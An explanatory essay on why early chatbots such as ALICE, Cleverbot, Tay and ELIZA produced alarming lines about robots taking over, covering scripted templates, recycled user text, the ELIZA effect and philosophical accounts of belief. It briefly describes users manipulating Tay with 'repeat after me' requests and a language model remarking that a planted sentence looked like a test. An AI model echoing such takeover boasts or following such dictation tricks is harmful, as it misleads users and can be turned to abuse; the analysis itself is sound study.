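*Anatomy of ALICE* provides an independent check on the 2001 copy. In it, Wallace prints an interview with ALICE about consciousness, and several of the replies match the file word for word, including one with a missing "a". In the interview, ALICE calls itself "the world's first self-conscious robot". The file has the same sentence as a template, with a blank after "self-" that the program fills with the user's own word. A user who asked whether ALICE was self-employed would presumably have been told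 that it was the world's first self-employed robot. Wallace follows the interview with the question "Who is lying?" and wonders whether it might be us, but the template suggests a simpler explanation, that the program was repeating the user's word.

Many of the boasts were unchanged after ten years. In the 2011 file, ALICE still claims to be "smarter than all the humans", and now also gives that reply to "Are you more intelligent than me?" It still says that robots rule and are superintelligent. The prediction that chat robots would replace Windows now refers to "Artificial Intelligence" instead of chat robots.

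The same file contains some much more sober replies, including one explaining that AI programs don't yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Its wording matches an introduction to the field by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", so it almost certainly comes from there. ALICE could therefore tell one user that robots were superintelligent and another, in McCarthy's words, that AI had a long way to go.

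The 2011 file doesn't contain the rules about when robots will take over or the upside-down laws. But it is much shorter than the 2001 file and refers to rules it doesn't contain, so ALICE must have used other files alongside it. The missing lines may have been in those files, so their absence from this one doesn't show that the writers decided to drop them.

### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

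A program can have internal states worth knowing about even if people wrote its sentences. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that a machine that only looked up stored replies would have no intelligence, however good the replies were, but some scripted programs do more than that. Colby's PARRY, which simulated a man who believed that the Mafia was after him, kept separate numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. Remarks that the program classed as threats or insults raised the numbers, and calmer exchanges let them fall again. The numbers helped determine the next reply, so PARRY answered ordinary questions fairly normally when they were low and became evasive or hostile when they were high.

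A simple experiment would show the difference between PARRY and ALICE. If someone asked PARRY a question, insulted it and then asked the question again, the insult might well make the second answer less friendly. If they did the same with ALICE, using the question "When will robots take over the world?", they would get "Sometime within our lifetime" both times, because that template doesn't use anything ALICE has stored.

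A hostile reply from PARRY therefore suggested that its number for anger was high and that the next few replies were likely to be hostile too. It is much more doubtful whether that number should be called "anger", since the program would have run the same way if Colby had named it "X". But anyone with the code can check that the number exists and see what raises it and which replies depend on it. A claim that some other scripted program secretly resents people should be checkable in the same way.

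If ALICE takes anything to be true, it is that the user has a particular name, such as Nancy. ALICE stores the name when the user gives it, keeps it through the conversation and uses it in many different replies, from "Yes I sure am alive" to the denial that it is stupid. Its lines about robot superiority don't depend on any comparable stored information.

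## Programs that repeat what users typed

The people who wrote ALICE's boasts knew they were writing lines for a robot, but most of the people who supplied Cleverbot's lines were only chatting with it. They could not know which stranger would later receive their words, or in reply to what message.

### How Cleverbot finds a reply

*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), an article by Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, explains the method by starting with an empty program. A user types "hello". The program stores this as something to say at the start of a conversation and, having no other line, prints "hello" back. The user types "how are you?", and the program stores that as something to say after "hello", so it now has two lines to choose from.

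With millions of lines in the store, the steps are much the same:

1. The program stores the user's new line, along with the conversation that led up to it.
2. It lines up the present conversation with the stored ones and looks for the greatest overlap.
3. It prints what a user typed at the matching point.

The program compares whole lines as strings of characters, without using grammar rules, so it can pick up a language its makers never taught it. Cleverbot could not fully handle Greek letters until late 2014. A year later it had stored nearly 40,000 rows of Greek, almost all from users.

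Tens of thousands of people may have answered "How are you?", and the program uses the earlier part of the conversation to choose among their answers. According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, the public version searched its database three times before each reply, and a stronger version for contests searched it 42 times. When nothing in the database fits well, the program still prints the closest match. In Radiolab's *Clever Bots* (2011), a radio producer told Cleverbot that an asteroid had hit his house that morning, and it replied, "I woke up at 1:00 pm this afternoon." Probably nobody had ever typed anything about an asteroid hitting a house, and the closest match was a remark about mornings.

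One of the presenters asked Rollo Carpenter, the program's creator, who was really speaking in such a reply. Carpenter said it was "one human being at some point in the past having said that".

The store grew from a few thousand conversations that Carpenter and some friends had with the program between 1988 and 1997. In September 2006 Carpenter told The Register that it held 11 million lines, a million more than three weeks earlier (*Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?*, 2006). He later told Radiolab that the first ten years online had produced about five million, but the figure he gave at the time is probably more reliable. Live Science put the total at about 65 million conversations in September 2011. By late 2015, Existor estimated that the program had been through 7 or 8 billion interactions, each a line from the program and a user's response. It had kept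 about 1.4 billion of them and was using 279 million to choose replies.

Cleverbot was therefore answering from less than 4% of everything users had ever typed to it. Much of the rest was missing because storage and processing power were limited. Existor also filtered what remained, using rules that largely banned swearing and explicit sexual remarks and favoured longer lines that didn't repeat themselves.

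### How a joke becomes an answer

Cleverbot shows users' questions to other users and stores their answers, which is probably how it acquired many of its replies about taking over the world. Suppose Cleverbot prints "I am very clever" and a user called Anna responds "Are you going to take over the world?" The program stores her question as a reply to that line. A week later Ben types "I am very clever", and Cleverbot prints Anna's question. As a joke, Ben types "Yes, and you will be my slave." The next person who types Anna's question may get Ben's answer.

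In a transcript, that would look like a machine announcing its plans. In fact it would be a human being's joke about his own.

Anna, Ben and their exchange are invented. The evidence for the loop comes from De Angeli and Carpenter's *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, which describes it for Jabberwacky's claims to be human. Applying it to questions about computer rule is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the program handles every subject the same way. Ben's wording is also realistic, since in one log printed in the paper, a user tells Jabberwacky "you are my slave" and orders it to give its name.

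Suppose Cleverbot has asked 1,000 users whether they will take over the world. Of these, 600 typed a plain "no", 250 changed the subject and 150 joked "yes". If the next user asked Cleverbot the same question and it picked one of these responses at random, the chance of an alarming answer would be 15%, the share of users who joked.

But the program looks for the best match with the whole conversation. Suppose that 200 of those users had already been joking about robots when the question came up, and that they were much more likely to say yes:

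| Conversation before the question | Users asked | Users who joked "yes" | Chance of an alarming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about robots | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Anything else | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A user who had spent ten minutes teasing Cleverbot about killer robots would be six times as likely to get an alarming answer as one who had been discussing lunch. If a question was oddly worded, Cleverbot might have only one close match stored, and a joke typed by a single user would become the answer.

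Filters can also raise the share without anyone at the company intending it. A plain "no" is short, and hundreds of them are repetitive, so rules that favour longer and more varied lines would tend to remove them and keep the jokes. If the rules removed half of the 600 noes and nothing else, the chance of an alarming answer in the example would rise from 15% to about 21%.

*Human or Not?* (2023) describes an online game in which players chatted briefly and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. Some players imitated a bot, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from human players. Still, 75.3% of these imitators' partners identified them as human. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies that bots had sent them earlier.

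If Cleverbot's users did the same, a joke could spread. Suppose its "yes" became well known, and 250 of the next 1,000 users asked the question also answered "yes". Then 400 of the 2,000 stored responses would be jokes, and the chance of an alarming answer would rise from 15% to 20%.

Other stored lines are quotes from films. In a contest transcript printed by The Register, a judge told Joan, one of Jabberwacky's characters, that the angles of a triangle were a matter of physics and maths. Joan replied, "A five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut." The line is from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and presumably a user had typed it. If a user had quoted *The Terminator*, Joan could have repeated a more alarming line in the same way.

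### Why Cleverbot claims to be human

Most people say yes when a chatbot asks whether they are human, and De Angeli and Carpenter give this as the reason Jabberwacky often claimed to be human. People also tell chatbots that they are talking to a robot, and De Angeli and Carpenter note that Jabberwacky often accused its users of being robots. In August 2005 a user called it a stupid robot, and it replied "Stupid maybe but no robot." When a contest judge asked Joan whether it was claiming to be the smartest human, it replied "Yes, why, what did you think I was saying?"

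A user in the forum thread *"Cleverbot" and the Turing Test* asked Cleverbot why it had said that it was human and the user wasn't. Cleverbot eventually replied, "I don't think you're human because it says that you're a bot." The "it" almost certainly referred to the website. Carpenter told Radiolab that the site stated plainly that Cleverbot was a bot, so an earlier user had probably pointed this out to the program, which then repeated it to this user.

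A chatbot can still deny being a machine when it composes its own replies instead of copying what users typed. In 2015 Existor trained a small neural network on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's conversations, so that it composed its replies word by word. When a user correctly told it "you are a rnn" (a recurrent neural network, which handles words in sequence), it replied "no i'm not." The next most likely reply on its list was "my name is cleverbot." *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) reports that Blender, a neural chatbot from Facebook, denied being a machine 70 times when asked in 100 different wordings whether it was a person or a machine, probably because its training data included people denying that they were robots.

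These cases are a problem for tests that reword a question and treat consistent answers as evidence of a view. Cleverbot claims to be human under many different wordings, and this claim is consistent with its denials that it is a robot and its accusations against users. Its answers agree because the users whose words it repeats were all humans talking to a machine, whereas a person who answered this way would clearly believe it. Users give different answers about whether they will take over the world, so Cleverbot does too.

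### What the maker told users

Cleverbot's website warned visitors about most of this. The Roundup, a school newspaper, quoted two of the notices. One said that Cleverbot "learns from real people" and might seem inappropriate. The other, for parents, said "Visitors never talk to a human, however convincing it is". Cleverbot's App Store page adds that the program imitates what people say and "is not made to be logical, give advice, or be useful".

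Carpenter told The Register that the program only imitated the intelligence of other people and had "nothing going on that we would think of as thinking". If he is right, the program cannot intend anything by a threat.

Carpenter had an obvious interest in saying so, because a company that lets strangers write its program's lines will want customers to know it doesn't endorse them. On its App Store page, the company tells people to use the program at their own risk. But it also had an interest in making the program sound clever. It opens the same page with "Talk to an app with Actual Intelligence!" and invites customers to make a friend. Carpenter's admission doesn't help that sales pitch, which makes it somewhat more believable. The admission also fits the program's behavior, as with the asteroid, or the user who got it to return a planted question about pounds of flax.

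Many users didn't believe the notices anyway. Carpenter told Radiolab that he got several emails a day from people who were sure the site was secretly connecting them to other humans. He thought there was some truth in this. The replies were words that other people had typed, though those people had usually left the site long ago.

The site also had a button marked "Think For Me!", which filled in the user's next line. The Roundup doesn't explain where those lines came from, but the store is the likely source. The user's half of a published Cleverbot conversation could therefore include lines typed by strangers.

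### MegaHAL and Tay

Somebody must first have typed any alarming sentence that Cleverbot produces. Shah (2016) explained to a school pupil, in *do you think that clever bot could be revolutionary*, that Cleverbot captures whole sentences from its users, while other designs build new sentences that people might never have said.

MegaHAL is a simple example. It takes a keyword from the user's remark and builds a sentence outward from it in both directions, choosing each new word by how often that word came before or after the same short run of words in the program's stored text. It makes many candidate sentences and favors the more surprising ones.

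Suppose one user has typed "Robots will take over the dull jobs" and another "My cats want to take over the world." After "take over the", the counts allow either "dull" or "world". MegaHAL could therefore print "Robots will take over the world", though neither user typed that sentence or was talking about robots ruling the world. It could also print "My cats want to take over the dull jobs."

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, produced both kinds of line. It had the persona of a young American, and Microsoft said it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within about 16 hours it had posted so many racist and abusive messages that Microsoft took it offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, a vice-president of the company, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who he said had exploited a weakness in the program. He did not describe the weakness.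 Tay returned by accident on 30 March and repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" until Microsoft removed it again.

Users dictated many of Tay's worst messages. A user could write "repeat after me", followed by a sentence, and Tay would post the sentence. Such a message shows what the user wanted Tay to say, but a screenshot that left out the request would hide that.

Other messages came without any such request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay seems to have composed this sentence, perhaps from pieces of what people had written elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell how much of it was new, because Microsoft never published the details of how Tay worked. It said only that it had used public data and material by its staff, including improvisational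 comedians.

Tay sent the messages "humans are super cool" and "i just hate everybody" to different users in separate conversations. People also shared these two messages as proof that it had changed its mind about humanity in a day, but nothing suggests that the second replaced the first. Tay also called feminism a cancer in one message and said it loved feminism in another.

### What people say to machines

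An alarming reply from Cleverbot is good evidence that somebody once typed that line to the program, at a point in a conversation that in some way resembled the current one. The reply is also evidence of how people talk to machines, and the logs show that they often do so very badly.

De Angeli and Carpenter examined the users' side of 146 conversations with Jabberwacky on 22 November 2004. Roughly 10% of the common word stems were insulting or offensive, and users called the program a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself. In a log from the following year, a user typed "I WILL KILL YOU! I WILL HUNT YOU DOWN!!!" and Jabberwacky replied "Please don't", then said it had to leave. When the user repeated the threat, it replied "Good." Unless a filter caught the threat, Jabberwacky could then have used it as a reply to somebody else. De Angeli did not think users were only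 having fun. Tysome, in *Times Higher Education*, quotes her as saying that it is sometimes "as though they feel the machines are a threat to humanity".

Cleverbot's answers are not a reliable measure of public opinion, though. Its users were an unusual group. More than 60% of those whose age Google Analytics estimated in September 2015 were between 18 and 24. Many users were joking, the filters removed some kinds of line more than others, and the matching rule picked whichever line suited the conversation. Cleverbot may also have applied a user's sincere opinion to the wrong subject. When Live Science asked how it got smarter, Cleverbot replied, "I don't really believe one can become 'smarter.'" Some user may well have believed that about people, but it isn't evidence of how Cleverbot worked.

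People get their opinions from others too. A girl who says that robots will take over the world may at first only be repeating her uncle's exact words. The opinion becomes hers when it starts to affect other things she thinks. She might decide that there is no point in training as a driver, or argue with a friend who disagrees, and she might give the idea up if the friend shows her that her uncle was wrong.

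Cleverbot has a weak version of this. Because it matches the whole conversation, a "yes" about taking over the world makes it more likely to draw its next lines from conversations in which somebody else said yes. It might keep up the role for several replies and even give reasons, but those would be an earlier user's reasons, and they would stop once a different conversation matched better. Existor admits that the program forgets names and preferences. The program also can't check whether two of its lines can both be true, because it only measures how well a line fits the conversation.

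If Existor deleted Ben's joke from the store, Cleverbot would lose one possible reply to Anna's question and perhaps a few follow-ups, but its answers about driving, uncles and the value of human beings would not change.

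## Why readers find the answers unsettling

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains why users read so much into the program's bland replies. His example is a patient who mentions a long boat ride to a psychiatrist and hears "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, and credits him with knowledge and insight, rather than concluding that he has never heard of boats. Because the patient supplies these assumptions, the same reply works equally well from a program that knows nothing about boats.

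Weizenbaum thought that an odd reply could even raise the listener's opinion of the speaker, because the listener has to think of a cleverer reason for it. This probably happens with some alarming lines. In the conversation between two chatbots that Thompson describes, ALICE mentioned that it lived in Oakland and asked where Jabberwacky was. Jabberwacky replied, "We have some unsettled business, my friend." This doesn't answer the question, but a reader can make sense of it by imagining that Jabberwacky holds a grudge, which makes the program seem more impressive than if it simply couldn't say where it was. Weizenbaum also wrote that if the listener has to make too many excuses for the speaker, or the excuses contradict each other, the listener may give up the whole flattering picture.

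Weizenbaum reported that some of ELIZA's users were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. Others knew that it was a program and confided in it anyway. He wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described the ELIZA effect more mildly, as a tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take as a sign that the machine was grateful.

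### Doubts about the secretary

The best-known evidence for the effect is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary. In the version in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), she had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

Weizenbaum did not always tell it this way. In a recording played by the podcast 99% Invisible, he asks her to his office and sits her down at the keyboard. Others have changed the story more. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* puts her request straight after the line "I am unhappy", which comes from a conversation Weizenbaum published separately and attributed to a "young lady". Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, point out that writers often merge the two women without evidence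 that they were the same person.

The published conversation isn't entirely reliable either. Berry and Ciston found an archived version from March 1965 in which the user hopes to get along with her father, rather than her mother as in the published version. They think Weizenbaum tidied the text and probably combined several conversations, and their research team has discussed whether the woman existed at all. They accept that the secretary used ELIZA, but the main evidence they give is Weizenbaum's own 1967 account. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly sure they had found her name.

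Even if every detail is right, the story shows less than people usually think. Someone writing a diary would also ask her boss to stop reading over her shoulder, and nobody would conclude that she thought the diary understood her. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam told 99% Invisible that her father's version seemed arrogant to her because he treated a human need as a sign of stupidity.

The other users' behaviour is also hard to interpret, because Weizenbaum told each new user to imagine a problem, pretend to be discussing it with a psychiatrist and never leave that role. Some of the intimacy he observed may therefore have been acting. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later found that many users also avoided questions likely to confuse the program, because they wanted to keep the illusion going.

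Weizenbaum had a stake in the story he told about ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him on an earlier board-game program, which he wrote to create a "powerful illusion" of intelligence and then explained in print. He said he had done the same with ELIZA. By 1976 he was also a prominent critic of AI, and a story about delusion suited his argument. *If software is narrative* (Natale, 2018) describes how ELIZA became the subject of competing stories that went well beyond what the program did.

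"Delusional" is probably too strong. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) reasonably objects that people constantly interpret what they hear, and that mistakes in doing so are normal and usually harmless. It argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly to study how people interpret machines. His 1966 paper discusses what difference the initial instructions make. It also proposes some good experiments that he never ran, such as making the program gradually worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it.

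### Experiments on readers and users

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) later tested the effect of instructions in *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI*. They asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support, telling one group that it cared about its users, another that it was manipulative and a third that it had no motives. These descriptions had no basis in how the chatbot worked. About half of each group talked to a program based on the language model GPT-3, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA.

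Afterwards, 88% of the people who had been told that the chatbot was caring thought it was, but only 44% of those who had been told that it was manipulative thought so. In the neutral group, 79% thought it had no motives. A single false sentence had still persuaded a large minority that a harmless program was trying to manipulate them. When the chatbot used GPT-3, people who expected it to be caring also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly in turn.

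A headline about a robot that wants to destroy humans probably works like the warning in this experiment, and readers see it before the reply. But the participants had their own conversations about mental health, while most people who see an alarming transcript read a few lines of someone else's conversation. The headline could matter more to these readers because they have less to judge by, or less because they are less invested in the exchange.

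People can also treat a computer socially without believing that it has a mind. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes an experiment in which people worked with a computer tutor and then rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it kinder ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher who is in the room. The participants were experienced computer users and denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. A reader may similarly feel uneasy about ALICE's threats while knowing that they came from a list of rules.

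Many people are less sure about modern systems. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two-thirds chose an answer above the bottom of the scale, though this includes people who thought the idea very unlikely. Those who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. Frequent use may make people more inclined to see a mind in the program, or people who already see one may enjoy using it more.

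None of this research can show whether ChatGPT has experiences, or whether a particular threat means anything. In the experiment on expectations, participants who trusted the chatbot and those who feared it used the same software.

### Wording that sounds human

Wording, unlike expectations, helps explain why one line from a chatbot is more disturbing than another. For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 replies that somebody had described as humanlike or harmful. Most came from language models, but some came from ELIZA, PARRY and Sophia. At least two researchers read each reply and noted anything that might make a program seem human. The team then sorted nearly 4,000 of these notes into 19 types of expression, including first-person statements, claims of emotion, comparisons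 with people and statements of intention.

ALICE's reply to users who call it stupid, "I will remember you said that when robots take over the World," combines several of these types. The word "I" suggests a self, and "I will" sounds like a settled intention. "Remember" suggests a mind that will outlast the conversation. The reply doesn't mention a feeling, but it implies that the insult hurt, which is an example of the type DeVrio and colleagues call vulnerability. If ALICE had printed "This program keeps a record of insults", it would have made much the same claim but sounded impersonal.

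The threat is also plausible coming from a computer. When a chatbot in the sample suggested going for brunch, the user asked how an AI could do that. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that claims better suited to a machine, such as Bing Chat's story about watching developers through their webcams, may be harder to dismiss. Computers do store what people type, so a threat to remember an insult is more believable than a threat to punch someone.

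ALICE's answer to "Are you going to take over the world?" has almost none of these features. "It seems like an inevitable outcome of evolution" has no "I" and expresses no feeling or intention. At most, "seems" suggests a point of view. The sentence could come from a biology textbook, and it sounds sinister only because it answers a question about ALICE's plans. DeVrio and colleagues read each reply together with the message it answered, which readers can't do when a screenshot crops that message out.

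A chatbot can't easily avoid sounding human by denying that it is human. DeVrio and colleagues note that "I'm just a language model!" may also sound human, because it suggests that the program knows what it is. ALICE's reply "No I am a mere robot" can seem human too, because it sounds modest.

The taxonomy lists wordings that could have this effect, and the researchers deliberately interpreted the replies generously when they made it. They did not test how strongly each type affects readers, so the taxonomy is a good guide to what to look for in an alarming reply, but it is not evidence that "I will" frightened anyone.

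### The influence of takeover stories

The idea behind ALICE's line about evolution was familiar to readers long before there were chatbots. Samuel Butler published an article called "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) a society bans machinery for fear of what it might become. Alan Turing referred to the novel in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. By the time ALICE went online, films about murderous computers had also been around for decades.

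Films about robots taking over the world influence the user's question, the chatbot's reply and how other people read it. A user asks a chatbot about taking over the world because robots do that in films, and the chatbot plays along with the joke. A stranger who later finds the reply online, without the joke, also recognises it from films, but reads the stock line as the machine's confession of what it has wanted all along.

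Some answers are menacing only to readers who know the story behind them. Rose's "I'm sorry. I can't do that" echoes HAL, which is just as polite while it is killing the crew, but anyone who hasn't seen the film will read the line as a polite refusal.

The literary scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz compared stories about robot revolts to horror fiction, because both begin with a stable world and then destroy the characters' confidence in it. Friendly threats may be more memorable than rude remarks because they follow the same pattern. The Philip K. Dick android's promise to keep its friend "warm and safe" in a people zoo offers reassurance and then undermines it in a single sentence.

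It is hard to know how much of the unease comes from fiction. Researchers could show people two versions of the same exchange, one about robots and one about cats, and ask which was more frightening. They would presumably choose the robots, but films would not be the only reason, because computers have become far more capable since ALICE's day. A worry can appear in a film and still be true. Stephen Hawking thought the *Terminator* films implausible, but still believed that AI could threaten human survival.

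### The opposite mistake

People who know about the ELIZA effect can make the opposite mistake of dismissing an answer that carries information. Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and dismisses it as a curiosity. He wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA, but even then they may have gone too far. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was much more sophisticated than its reputation as a simple imitation therapist suggests.

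A device can be informative even when we know how it works. A thermometer is still worth reading once we understand it. Similarly, a hostile reply from PARRY gave information about the number it stored for anger, even though Colby could explain every step that produced the reply.

People find it hard to stop dismissing alarming answers because they are usually right to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of 100 alarming replies are jokes or borrowed lines, and the other two each reveal a serious fault. Someone who dismisses all 100 will be right 98 times but miss both faults.

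People can also easily make the mistake of applying a correct judgement about one program to another. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* claims that when a user changes direction or refers to something earlier in the conversation, language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA". This was a poor description of the best models even in 2024, and later ones can work through long tasks in which most steps depend on earlier ones. The fact that people were wrong to see a mind in ELIZA doesn't show that language models lack one.

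A tester hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus, a language model, a question about it. The model remarked that somebody might have inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". DeVrio and colleagues list this reply among the expressions that make a program seem intelligent. A wary reader might have dismissed it as an imitation of how people talk, and missed that the model had correctly suspected a test.

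## When an answer counts as a system's own view

Claude 3 Opus guessed correctly that the sentence about pizza might be a test, but that doesn't show whether it suspected anything in the way a person does. Whether it did depends partly on what it takes to have a view, which philosophers debated long before language models existed. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a single sentence, so suppose that several very different machines have each produced ALICE's line "robots are superior".

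### A machine that looks up every reply

Turing suggested in 1950 that people could judge a machine by its conversation. It would pass if a judge couldn't tell its typed replies from a person's. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass and yet have no intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. His argument goes like this:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
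2. In principle, a large team could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write them all as one definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge responds, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
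4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
5. But all it does is find lines and print them. In Block's words, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers."
6. Sensible conversation is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

Now suppose the team had decided that Aunt Bertha admires robots. For an hour, the machine would give the judge answers defending the claim that robots are superior. Its answer would stay the same if the judge reworded the question, and it would be consistent with the machine's other answers. Both usually count as evidence that a system holds a view, but the only view here would be the one the writers had imagined for Aunt Bertha.

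Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant to people who don't know how he does it.

ALICE resembles Block's machine but is smaller and less complete. Block supposes, for illustration, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. ALICE has far fewer rules and mostly matches only the user's last remark, which is why it contradicts itself and Block's Aunt Bertha machine wouldn't. Block suggested that a machine more like ALICE, with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person, since ordinary people get bored and stop listening.

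One objection is that every machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even if their parents worked hard to produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block doesn't require a machine to work like a brain. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

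*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the lookup machine has no intelligence, but says the fault is in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. If so, a good enough judge might detect it through conversation alone, though the few lines in a typical published transcript would hardly be enough.

### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, no matter how the program works.

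Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones passed in. The people outside call the symbols they pass in a story and questions, and the ones he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would look like a native speaker's, though he wouldn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand them either, because it would have nothing that he doesn't already have in the room. He names ELIZA as one of the programs the argument applies to.

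Suppose one of the questions is "Are humans better than robots?" and the rules lead him to hand out the Chinese for "No, robots are superior." He might strongly disagree with that answer if somebody translated it for him. The sentence is certainly not his view, though it could be the view of whoever wrote the rules.

The best-known response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while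 the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

Searle is too quick to conclude that the system can't understand Chinese if the man doesn't, just because the system is part of him. Parts often have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man's kidney may weigh 150 grams, but the man weighs far more. This objection shows only that the system might understand Chinese. The evidence that it does is its good answers, and Searle disputes that good answers are enough.

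Searle's argument is also of limited use to someone reading a transcript, because it leads to the same conclusion about ALICE as about the most capable language model. It can't help the reader distinguish a borrowed joke from a lasting hostility that will affect many of a program's later replies. Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he argues that it would need causal powers equal to a brain's.

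### Belief as a means of prediction

A single answer is weak evidence of a belief, even when a person gives it. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. The biologist said no, and the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett doubts that the man really believed rabbits were birds, and we would need to know much more about him before concluding that he did.

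Dennett's rule is that a system believes something if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. To apply the rule, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a chess program, since the observer can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

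Attributing a view to a system has to help us predict its behaviour better, or anything would count as having views. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but that only lets us predict that it will stay put, which we already knew.

Contempt for humans is little better as an interpretation of ALICE. A chatbot that despised people should agree that humans are worthless, but going by the 2001 file, ALICE would reply by asking what if robots were worthless. It should also be rude to a user who dislikes robots, but ALICE would say that it likes humans. And it would have no reason to bring the subject up when asked about thermodynamics, yet ALICE would give the destruction of all humans as the first law. The matching rules predict all three replies and the boasts as well,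 so contempt adds nothing to the explanation.

A user who had never seen the file might still predict a few answers correctly by assuming that the program felt contempt. Dennett accepts that attributing attitudes in this way can work in unlikely cases, and mentions an electrician who explained lightning as always wanting the best way to the ground. But the user would make better predictions by assuming that somebody had filled the program with robot jokes.

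*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a useful condition, that attributing beliefs should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and its desire for food and beliefs about how to get it unify this behaviour. ALICE's boasts have no such desire or belief in common. A single matching procedure produces them, along with its modest replies and its invitations to download the program.

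It is also hard to say that ALICE's line is about robots. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat's control mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. They would be more clearly about heat if the thermostat had several ways of detecting cold and several ways of dealing with it, because it would then no longer work in a tank or a train. Similarly, ALICE's program would run exactly as before if somebody replaced "robot" with "badger" throughout its file.

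Dennett and Block seem to disagree about the lookup machine. An observer could predict its replies well by crediting it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs, so by Dennett's rule it apparently has them. Dennett could answer that nobody can build it. He argues that a versatile system needs a rich internal organisation to keep behaving so predictably, and that his rule therefore severely limits what can be inside a real believer. So for machines that people can build, good predictions may be a fair guide to internal organisation.

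### Recombined text

The accounts differ more sharply over language models. A model given the words "The cat sat on the" assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before a model becomes a commercial chatbot, its makers usually fine-tune it to make it more likely to give replies that people rate highly.

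In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model stitches words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to their meaning. Readers then supply the meaning, as ELIZA's users did.

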